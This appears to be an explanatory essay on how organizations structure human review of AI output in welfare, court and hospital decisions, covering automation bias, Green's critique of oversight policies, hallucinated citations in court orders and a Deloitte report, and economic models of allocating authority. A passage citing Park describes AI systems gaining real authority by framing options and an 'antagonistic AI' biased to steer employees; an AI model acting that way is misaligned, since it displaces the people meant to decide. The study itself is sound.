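# How organizations can structure human judgment when AI output is used in consequential decisions

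## Why a human reviewer is not enough

Human oversight of AI means that a person examines what an AI system produces and has some power to change it, before or after it takes effect. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and courts rely on it when they use AI in *consequential decisions*, those that materially affect a person's health, liberty, money, work or legal position. The system supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft, and an official or a professional signs off. Much of the research concerns scoring algorithms that are simple by 2026 standards, but the person signing off faces the same basic choice of whether to accept the output, whatever the system.

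From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, the computer used 24 pieces of data about each person. Around 30% were placed in the third profile, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice the centres offered them little. Clerks could refuse the computer's result, but in early statistics they refused just under 1 in 100.

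That figure mostly reflects the clerks' lack of time to consider a case in detail and their fear of trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The clerks probably weren't accepting the results because they thought they were good, since 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

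The clerk was the *reviewer*, the person assigned to examine AI output, and an *override* is a human decision that departs from that output. Clerks held *formal authority*, the recognized right to make or change a decision. Many of them lacked *real authority*, which is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. *Nominal review* exists on paper, but the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or power to carry it out. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and treats it as a problem of organizational control as well as psychology. The *point of use* is the step at which AI output first influences the decision, which can come well before anyone signs anything.

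An organization can try to make its reviewers better at reading AI output through training, explanations and warnings. It can also change the conditions under which they decide, such as how many cases they get in a day, what the file contains, who must agree to an override, and what happens to the careers of reviewers who override often. An organization can do both, but the first cannot replace the second, because training would not have given a Polish clerk another ten minutes or a different manager.

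### Automation bias and undue distrust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. It leads to omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows bad advice even though they have evidence against it. Expertise does not remove the bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

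*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a system works reliably, it is rational for reviewers to turn their attention to other tasks. People also learn to be careless when nothing bad happens for a while.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Ben Green gathered evidence of both mistakes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Overriding a score is not necessarily a mistake, because the score leaves out things a judge has to weigh, but the harsher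 treatment of Black defendants with the same scores is harder to excuse.

Individual reviewers are hard to improve because they can err in two opposite ways, by trusting wrong outputs and by distrusting correct ones. A warning that the system makes mistakes may well make reviewers more suspicious of its wrong outputs, but there is no reason to expect them to trust its correct outputs as much as before. Explanations have a mixed record. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, which the European Data Protection Supervisor also describes, accuracy dropped significantly when wrong recommendations came with simple, readable explanations. Training does better. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people who encountered system errors in training could become better at spotting them later. Still, Green notes that automation bias persists after training and after explicit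 instructions to verify the output.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green argues against policies that let governments use algorithms as long as a human oversees them.

1. Governments treat human oversight as the thing that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.
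2. People mostly cannot do the overseeing. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a rubber stamp. Judges and child welfare workers already have discretion, and most of the research Green reviews finds people using it to override algorithms for the worse. As for "meaningful" input, none of the seven documents defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree, should understand the algorithm and should weigh all the relevant information. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings are already free to disagree, and the record on explanations and automation bias gives little hope for the rest.
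3. The human's presence therefore creates a false sense of security, and agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence there is no point in having one, and if it may, the court's original worries about its accuracy and fairness come back.
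4. Blame moves down to the operator. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief put it down to "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The argument depends mostly, but not entirely, on the second step. Green thinks that blame would still shift to people lower down even if reviewers did their job well, and that excellent review of an unjust tool would only make the tool harder to oppose. These are objections to particular uses of algorithms, and better reviewing could not answer them.

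Green would keep both people and algorithms, but he proposes that agencies earn permission to use an algorithm in two stages. First, the agency must show in writing that the use crosses no red line (Green would ban police facial recognition outright), that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is good, the algorithm can make most or all of the decision. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm is used only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit.

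The justification also has to cover the human review. Green wants experiments showing that people can perform the oversight the agency plans. The first would use laypeople, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and later ones would use practitioners. Monitoring continues after launch. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

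The second stage does not carry over easily to a bank or a private hospital, because neither has an electorate. But any organization can apply the first stage and, before relying on its reviewers, ask for evidence that they catch errors.

### Whether bad review counts against all review

A defender of human oversight can accept nearly all of Green's evidence and still dispute the conclusion, because a review that fails under bad conditions is evidence about those conditions. Polish clerks with no time and a nervous manager would have done badly with almost any tool. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) makes this complaint about the research generally, saying that it focused on people's cognitive limitations and never systematically investigated their circumstances. Using the Polish system as a test case, Sztandar-Sztanderska found that policy, organization, professionalism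 and technology all shaped how frontline staff oversaw the algorithm.

Some reviewers do succeed. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person picks if it has several. For certain tasks, accuracy was higher when people chose only from the proposed set. The designers had changed which cases people received and which answers they could choose from, without training them to interpret the output better.

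Green responds with an argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation. Organizations bring in a system because it does a task better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, even though checking can be harder than doing the task. This argument seems right when the reviewer sees only the data the system used. It is weaker when the reviewer has information the system lacked, for example because a claimant has phoned to say that the employer's records are out of date. Whether reviewers have such information depends a good deal on how the organization sets up the work.

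So the reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. Green does not quite make that claim, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. But the reply does not show that any particular arrangement works. American judges have about as much formal authority as a reviewer could want, yet by Green's account their overrides still typically made decisions worse. Better conditions are probably necessary but may not be sufficient. It therefore seems worth keeping Green's default, which is to assume that a given form of review does not work until somebody has shown that it does.

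### Four conditions for effective oversight

Which conditions, then? Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if four things hold:

- The person has causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
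- The person has epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would lead to.
- The person has self-control, meaning the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- The person has fitting intentions, meaning a real wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. It is unfair to blame someone for the outcome if they lack one of the three, and this changes how we should judge blame in the Detroit case.

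An organization almost completely controls its reviewers' causal power, because it decides whether they may override the AI and whether an override changes anything. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where a reviewer's objections have no effect by default.

The organization also controls much of the reviewer's epistemic access, since it sets the time per case, decides whether the reviewer can see the underlying files, and chooses whom to hire and train. The rest depends on what the supplier discloses about the system and on the reviewer's own expertise. Power and knowledge may also be connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This finding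 concerns how participants felt and doesn't show how well they would have performed.

A reviewer's self-control depends partly on working conditions. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and exhaustion has the same effect. Employers set the shifts and decide how dull the job is, but they cannot control how much reviewers sleep.

Reviewers' intentions are the hardest thing to control. No procedure can make them good, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests only that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Organizations can more easily undermine them. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, could in theory override the output. But the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that performance targets rewarded the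 volume of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without proper review. There is a similar dispute over naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth that predicts how long patients will need in a nursing home. The company called its algorithm merely a guide. *Denied by AI*, an investigative series by the health news outlet STAT, reports that the company also set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees came under pressure to comply or lose their jobs.

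Smaller rules can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues expect that if reviewers must file a report only when they override the AI, some will agree with it despite having doubts.

Sterz and colleagues reached the four conditions by argument and did not measure whether reviewers who meet them catch more errors. They also left words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because reviewers need different amounts of power and knowledge to oversee a factory robot than a university admissions tool. An organization can use the conditions to decide what to examine, but they do not specify how much is enough.

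### A benefits office with 7.2 minutes per claim

An invented example makes the trade-offs concrete. A benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day. For each one an AI system recommends an outcome, and 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Nobody knows in advance which 50. The office has 20 reviewers with 6 working hours each:

$$20 \times 6 \times 60 = 7{,}200 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \frac{7{,}200}{1{,}000} = 7.2 \text{ minutes per claim}.$$

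If reviewers check every claim, each handles 50 a day, and the AI's recommendation is wrong for 2 or 3 of them on average. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 95% of the time, so even a sensible person can gradually develop automation bias.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct. The *wrong-override rate* is the share of correct AI outputs that they change for the worse. If this office's reviewers overrode the AI as rarely as the Polish clerks did, in just under 1 case in 100, they would make fewer than 10 overrides a day. Even if every override corrected an error, more than 40 wrong decisions would still go out each day, and the catch rate would be below 20%. Telling reviewers to override more often is risky because 950 of the daily recommendations are correct, so each percentage point added to the wrong-override rate creates 9.5 new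 errors a day.

A reviewer has an average of 7.2 minutes per claim to open the file, read it, check anything that looks odd and record a decision. The office can spend longer on some claims, but an hour on a doubtful one uses up the time for more than eight ordinary ones.

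## Knowing when AI output has entered a decision

The benefits office can plan its 7.2 minutes per claim because it bought the AI system and knows that every claim comes with a recommendation. Many organizations don't know when AI output has entered their decisions. Suppose an intake clerk pastes a claimant's medical letters into a public chatbot and puts the summary in the file. The summary looks like any other paragraph, so the reviewer won't know to apply any rules about checking AI output. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, points out that a policy of extra review for high-risk AI covers only the uses the organization finds.

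### How AI output loses its origin

AI output often reaches a decision in several steps. Someone copies or summarizes it and passes it on, and a colleague relies on it, perhaps without knowing where it came from. In the clerk's case, AI output enters the decision through the summary. It has already influenced what the reviewer will believe about the claimant's health by the time the office's own system makes a recommendation.

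Caveats can disappear along with information about where the material came from. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarizes it accurately, a manager turns the analysis into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, yet the executive may never see the assumption on which the recommendation depends. A one-page summary can avoid this by keeping the crucial assumption, while a long report can still bury it. Hill argues from existing theory and has no data on how often this happens, but the argument is plausible given how often detail is lost when a report is condensed into a slide.

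A score from a known system is the easiest output to trace, because the software can write it into the case file with the date and version. Drafts from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude are harder to trace because users edit them, and afterwards nobody can see which sentences came from the model. When staff use AI without disclosing it, the organization has no log to consult and may not know that AI was used.

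### Undisclosed use by staff

Undisclosed use of AI at work is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work, more often free public tools than ones their employer provided. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees have used AI output without evaluating it.

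Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) covers a survey of US workers by the software company WalkMe, in which the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The fall could mean that workers are hiding their AI use less or that they are hiding it more carefully, since these surveys rely on people to admit to something they are hiding. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

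Staff have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, describes an experiment in which participants rated a colleague's competence and laziness, and whether they would recommend the colleague for a prominent project. A ban adds another reason, because disclosing AI use then means admitting misconduct. Bans evidently don't prevent much of the use. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office workers had used AI tools they thought their employer did not permit.

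Asking people directly whether they used AI may help. Among the freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), the most common approach (39%) was to disclose AI use only if the client asked, while 7% would not disclose it. The sample was small (the 39% was 16 people), and employees may behave differently from freelancers. Still, asking when people hand over work probably gets more of them to disclose AI use than a policy they read once.

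### The withdrawn court orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on June 30 in a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had done so without authorization and without telling anyone, and that his policy, which he gave staff only verbally at the time, prohibited generative AI for research and drafting. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but this early draft went onto the docket, the court's official record of the case, without that review. On July 22 a lawyer for CorMedix sent a letter listing misstated case outcomes and fake quotes, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws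 opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Xira, a legal website, reported that shareholders in a related lawsuit had already cited the opinion as precedent.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on July 20 in a lawsuit over the state's laws on diversity, equity and inclusion. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information from the docket for a first draft. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that the court issued an early draft without the usual levels of review. The order treated non-parties as parties, relied on quotations that do not exist and cited declarations from people who appear nowhere in the record, as Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) complained to the judge. The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order on July 23.

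Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his multi-level review. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

Both judges blamed the release of an unreviewed draft. That is probably right but incomplete, since neither explained how an early draft reached the docket. Neals's ban still depends on staff obeying it, and his intern had already disobeyed one. Wingate's requirement to print cited cases works even if a clerk hides the AI use, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. But it would not have caught every error in his own order. To notice an invented declaration, the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the case record.

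Both judges mention in footnotes that their cite-checking tools contain AI. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools that now have AI built in. Any organization that writes a disclosure rule has to draw a similar line, or its staff will have to disclose even routine tools such as spellcheckers.

### The Deloitte report

Disclosure can also fail when the client knows that AI is in use. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. Letters the department later released show that it had agreed to specific AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations.

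According to Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government* (2025), the published report contained three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quote from a Federal Court judgment. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) recounts that a University of Sydney academic recognized that the report cited a book a colleague had never written. Deloitte apologized to the department and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. In September the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte had given that explanation in a letter to the Department of Finance.

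Rishniw demanded the final instalment of 97,587.11 dollars back, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte refunded the money, about 22% of the original contract value, but maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. It also added a note on AI to the report's methodology, but said in its letter that the note covered only the use the department had approved.

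Knowing that Deloitte was using AI did not help the department, because it had approved AI for one task and the errors came from other tasks. Approval therefore needs to specify tasks as well as tools.

### Similar failures in 2026

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for incorrect AI-generated citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports. The firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies. A second internal review also missed the errors, according to PYMNTS, and opposing lawyers found them.

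The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer knew where the draft had come from, but that didn't prevent the errors because he didn't check it.

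Errors also spread between organizations. In 2026 the accounting firms KPMG and EY withdrew reports after GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found false citations in them. Only 5 of the 45 citations in KPMG's report correctly pointed to their source, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. EY's Canadian firm had cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. Infobae reports that GPTZero traced the reference to a finance blog, which had invented it months earlier, and that EY's research tool had copied it. An organization can label what its own staff produce with AI, but material from outside usually arrives without a label.

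These cases came to light because anyone can look up a citation. The lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected about 1,600 court documents with AI errors from 35 countries, but his database is crowd-sourced and contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how common such errors are. A misleading summary of a claimant's medical letters would be much harder to spot, and usually no opposing lawyer reads a benefits file.

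### Tools for keeping track

A *register* lists the decisions in which staff may use AI, with the system and the permitted task for each. New York's state courts have something similar, a policy that limits staff to a set list of tools, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. Interim guidance for US federal courts encourages them to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). The main drawback of a register is that someone has to revisit an entry whenever a supplier changes the model or adds an AI feature to software the organization already owns. A register also omits any use that nobody reports.

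Many workplaces have no official policy on AI. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Nearly a quarter had no official policy, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work*.

A *provenance label* is a mark of origin that stays attached to the output. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, police agencies must require a label on any report that an officer writes even partly with AI. The label names the program and states that the officer used AI, and the officer signs to verify the facts. Labels take little effort when software adds them automatically. But they don't work when someone copies the text without the label, and a label on a whole document doesn't show which parts need checking. If nearly every document has one, readers will probably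 stop noticing. Labels on individual passages or data fields are more useful, but they require software that keeps them attached during editing.

Under a *disclosure duty*, each person who passes work on must state whether they used AI, for which task, and what they checked. This takes time. At 30 seconds per claim, the benefits office would spend

$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 500 \text{ minutes a day}$$

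on each handoff, equal to about 7% of its reviewers' 7,200 minutes. The duty fails when staff expect honesty to hurt them, and Deloitte's experience shows that people can ignore a written policy. A required question on the handoff form should help, provided that managers don't treat a truthful answer as a confession. Even so, some people will learn to tick "no" without thinking.

The organization can also keep a *record of the original output*, before anyone edits it. California requires police agencies to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report, with an audit trail of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Axon's Draft One program writes police reports from body-camera audio, but in 2025 EFF, a US digital rights group, reported that the program did not store its original drafts. An Axon product manager said that the company wanted to spare its customers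 "disclosure headaches". Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists audit trails and usage reports, but a log of who used the program cannot replace the original draft.

The product manager had a point, since an organization that keeps old drafts has to store and protect them and may have to hand them over in court. But if an officer's testimony contradicts the report and the officer blames the AI, nobody can check that claim without the draft. With only final decisions on file, the benefits office could not tell an override from an agreement, so it could not calculate a catch rate or a wrong-override rate. Even a good archive won't include what staff do with a chatbot on their own phones.

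An organization can keep a faulty document without leaving it in circulation. Wingate refused to put his flawed order back on the public docket because he did not want people to cite it, but the clerk's office keeps a copy.

### A specimen record for one claim

In this invented claim, the AI system recommends refusal because an employer's pay record shows too much income. The claimant has phoned to say her employer has since cut her hours. The case record has to serve the reviewer, anyone with more authority who takes over the case (*escalation*), and a later audit.

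Software can fill in most of the fields. The intake clerk answers the question about other AI use, and the reviewer enters the evidence checked and the reason for the decision. The reviewer does this whether they agree with the AI or override it, so that nobody can avoid paperwork by agreeing.

| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Housing support, no. 2291, received March 3 | Review, escalation, audit |
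| AI system and version | Eligibility system, version 4.2 | Audit |
| Data the system used | Application form; employer's pay record for January | Review, escalation |
| Original AI output | Refuse: monthly income above the limit | Review, escalation, audit |
| Other AI use in the file | Intake clerk summarized the landlord's letter with the office chatbot and compared the summary with the letter; original attached | Review, escalation |
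| Reviewer and time spent | Reviewer 14; opened 10:02, decided 10:11 | Audit |
| Evidence checked | Note of the claimant's call; February payslip | Escalation, audit |
| Decision and reason | Approve: the January pay record is out of date | Escalation, audit |
| Departure from AI output | Yes (override) | Audit |
| Escalation | None | Escalation, audit |
| Later correction or appeal | None as of June 3 | Audit |

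## Who holds the right to decide

In the example claim, reviewer 14 approved housing support after the AI system recommended refusing it. The approval stood because the office lets its reviewers make the final decision. The office could instead let every AI recommendation take effect unless a reviewer stops it in time, or pay only when both the reviewer and the AI approve. Under either rule, the office might have refused the same claim.

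### Four arrangements and their defaults

There are four main ways to divide authority between a person and an AI system. They differ most in what happens when nobody acts, for example because a reviewer is off sick or the queue is too long.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with AI advice | Nothing takes effect | The claimant waits for an answer |
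| The AI decides unless a person intervenes | The AI output takes effect | The AI's refusal goes out |
| The AI decides some cases and people decide the rest | The AI's cases go through and the others wait | Some claimants get an answer at once and others queue |
| The person and the AI must agree | The existing position continues | A new claimant gets nothing; a claimant up for renewal keeps her payments |

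Leaving the decision to a person as a precaution can cause harmful delays. A tenant can lose her home while her file waits for review. A backlog also gives managers a reason to hurry reviewers, who then have less time to find errors in the AI's recommendations.

If an AI's decision takes effect unless a person intervenes, doing nothing counts as approval. This can work when mistakes are easy to undo. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar arrangement between managers and subordinates, called contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the manager can stop the project later, at some loss. The manager therefore steps in only when the mistake would do more harm than stopping the project. A benefits office can stop a monthly payment in this way, but it can't do much for someone who has already lost her flat because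 of a wrongful refusal.

Dividing the cases gives people more time for the ones they keep. If the AI settled 700 of the office's 1,000 daily claims alone, the reviewers would have

$$\frac{7{,}200}{300} = 24 \text{ minutes}$$

for each of the rest. But if the 50 errors fell evenly across all claims, 35 of them would be among the 700 that nobody reads. The extra time is worth having only if the office is good at choosing which claims to hand over.

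An agreement rule has to specify which outcome needs agreement. If the reviewer and the AI must both approve a claim, either one can block a payment, and the office will refuse more people. If both must agree to refuse it, either one can get the claim paid, and the office will pay more people it shouldn't. Aghion and Tirole note that splitting authority between superiors with conflicting aims can make a veto more likely and can lead each of them to investigate more instead of relying on the other. It's less clear that a reviewer paired with an AI would investigate more, since she might equally relax, knowing that her signature alone can't do any harm.

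### Why the person who signs may not be in control

Aghion and Tirole wrote about companies, not AI. In their model, an agent, such as a division manager, studies possible projects and recommends one to a principal, such as a chief executive. The principal can always overrule the agent, but to do so sensibly she must put effort into learning about the projects herself. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best and has both formal and real authority. If she doesn't, she approves the recommendation, because a blind choice could land on a disastrous project. The agent then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

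It therefore makes sense for an uninformed boss to rubber-stamp an agent's recommendations, as long as their aims are reasonably close. A reviewer at the benefits office who hasn't read the file is in much the same position, since the AI is usually right.

The theory also describes conditions that shift real authority downwards. A principal with too many activities to supervise has little time for each and endorses many poor projects. A principal facing an urgent decision makes only a cursory check. An organization can therefore give real authority to an AI system unintentionally by raising the caseload or shortening the deadline.

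The form of the advice also affects decisions. US bail judges often receive a prediction of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and some also receive a recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works.

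Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if it goes badly. The judges made the final decision with or without a recommendation. An organization that wants its staff to form their own view could show them the prediction without the recommendation.

When an organization uses a general-purpose model from an outside company, that company may hold some of the real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on everything. Park tested versions of GPT, Claude and Llama on 20 scenarios with two options each, and compared Llama before and after alignment training. In this stage, a vendor fits a model to values such as safety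 and honesty. Park found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

Some rigidity is desirable, since a model that any manager could persuade to recommend anything would be a poor adviser. The experiments measured the models' recommendations, which managers might have ignored. But an organization that buys such a model can change only its own prompts and procedures, and it may not discover the model's limits until it needs an unusual answer.

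### The Athey, Bryan and Gans model

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to examine when an organization should give an AI formal authority over a decision. In the model, an employee and an AI system each try to find out which of several options is best.

- The organization's favourite option is worth $B$ to the organization and $\beta b$ to the employee.
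- The employee's favourite is worth $b$ to the employee and $\alpha B$ to the organization.
- Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and the remaining options are bad enough that neither would choose blindly.

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the employee picks his own favourite, the organization gets 90% of the benefit it could have had.

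With probability $E$, the AI learns the value of every option, at no extra cost, and picks the one the organization prefers. The employee learns these values with probability $e$, which he chooses. This takes effort $g(e)$, which rises more and more steeply as $e$ increases. The organization first assigns the right to decide, and the employee then chooses his effort. Whoever lacks the right to decide reports what they have found, and the other chooses an option.

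If the employee has authority, he takes his own favourite when he is informed. Otherwise he accepts the AI's suggestion, if it has one. The organization's expected payoff is

$$u_H = e\alpha B + (1-e)EB.$$

If the AI has authority, the organization gets its favourite whenever the AI is informed, and falls back on the employee when it isn't:

$$u_{AI} = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B.$$

How hard will the employee work? Under his own authority he expects $eb + (1-e)E\beta b - g(e)$. Finding the answer gives him $b$, but he gives up the $E\beta b$ that he could have expected from the AI's suggestion. He works until the gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

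$$(1-E\beta)b = g'(e).$$

Under AI authority he expects $E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g(e)$, and the condition becomes

$$(1-E)b = g'(e).$$

Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the left side is never larger under AI authority, and neither is his effort. His work always counts when he decides, but when the AI decides, it counts only if the AI has found nothing. Athey and colleagues say that under AI authority he is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". A better AI reduces his effort under both arrangements because it leaves him less to add.

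Call his effort $e_H$ under his own authority and $e_{AI}$ under the AI's. Setting $u_{AI} > u_H$ and cancelling terms, the AI should decide when

$$(1-E)\,\alpha\, e_{AI} > (\alpha - E)\, e_H.$$

If $E$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, the right side is zero or negative, so AI authority is at least as good however hard the employee would have worked. If $E$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the organization has to weigh the benefit of an AI that decides in line with its interests against the loss of the employee's effort.

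For a worked case, take $g(e) = e^2/2$, $b = B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The effort conditions give $e_H = 1 - 0.5E$ and $e_{AI} = 1 - E$. At $E = 0.5$,

$$u_H = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.80, \qquad u_{AI} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.725.$$

| AI's chance of finding the answer ($E$) | Who decides | Employee's effort ($e$) | Organization's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
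| 0 (no AI) | Employee | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | Employee | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | AI | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.9 | Employee | 0.55 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.10 | 0.909 |

With these numbers, the organization should switch to AI authority once $E$ passes 0.875. The gain from switching is only 0.009 at $E = 0.9$ and reaches 0.05 with a perfect AI.

The working paper also gives a closed-form condition for the cost function $g(e) = e^{1+\gamma}/(1+\gamma)$, and this condition doesn't follow from the paper's own effort conditions. It has the ratio of the two efforts upside down. At $\gamma = 1$, which is the worked case, it reduces to $\alpha\beta \le 1$. That is always true, so the AI should always decide, yet the payoffs at $E = 0.5$ favour the employee. For $E$ below $\alpha$, the condition that does follow is

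$$\frac{1-E}{1-E/\alpha} > \left(\frac{1-E\beta}{1-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The slip leaves the general comparison and the effort result intact.

In the first row of the table, the organization oddly does better with no AI than with a mediocre one. This is partly because the cost function lets an employee working alone find the answer every time, which the general model rules out by making certainty infinitely costly. But Athey and colleagues do argue that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its people working. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", biased towards options the employee dislikes so that he works harder to avoid them. A benefits office could hardly defend that, because the worse recommendations would harm claimants. It would do better to find another way to give reviewers a reason to read carefully.

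The model omits much that matters in such an office. In its basic version, the AI either finds the right answer or reports nothing, whereas the office's AI recommends an outcome for every claim, right or wrong. An extension lets the AI recommend a worse option, but an employee who has learned nothing still accepts the recommendation. The employee can be selfish but is never mistaken about what he has found. He also chooses freely how much effort to make, while a reviewer's caseload limits the time available for each claim. The model also leaves out pay, job design and the people affected by the decision.

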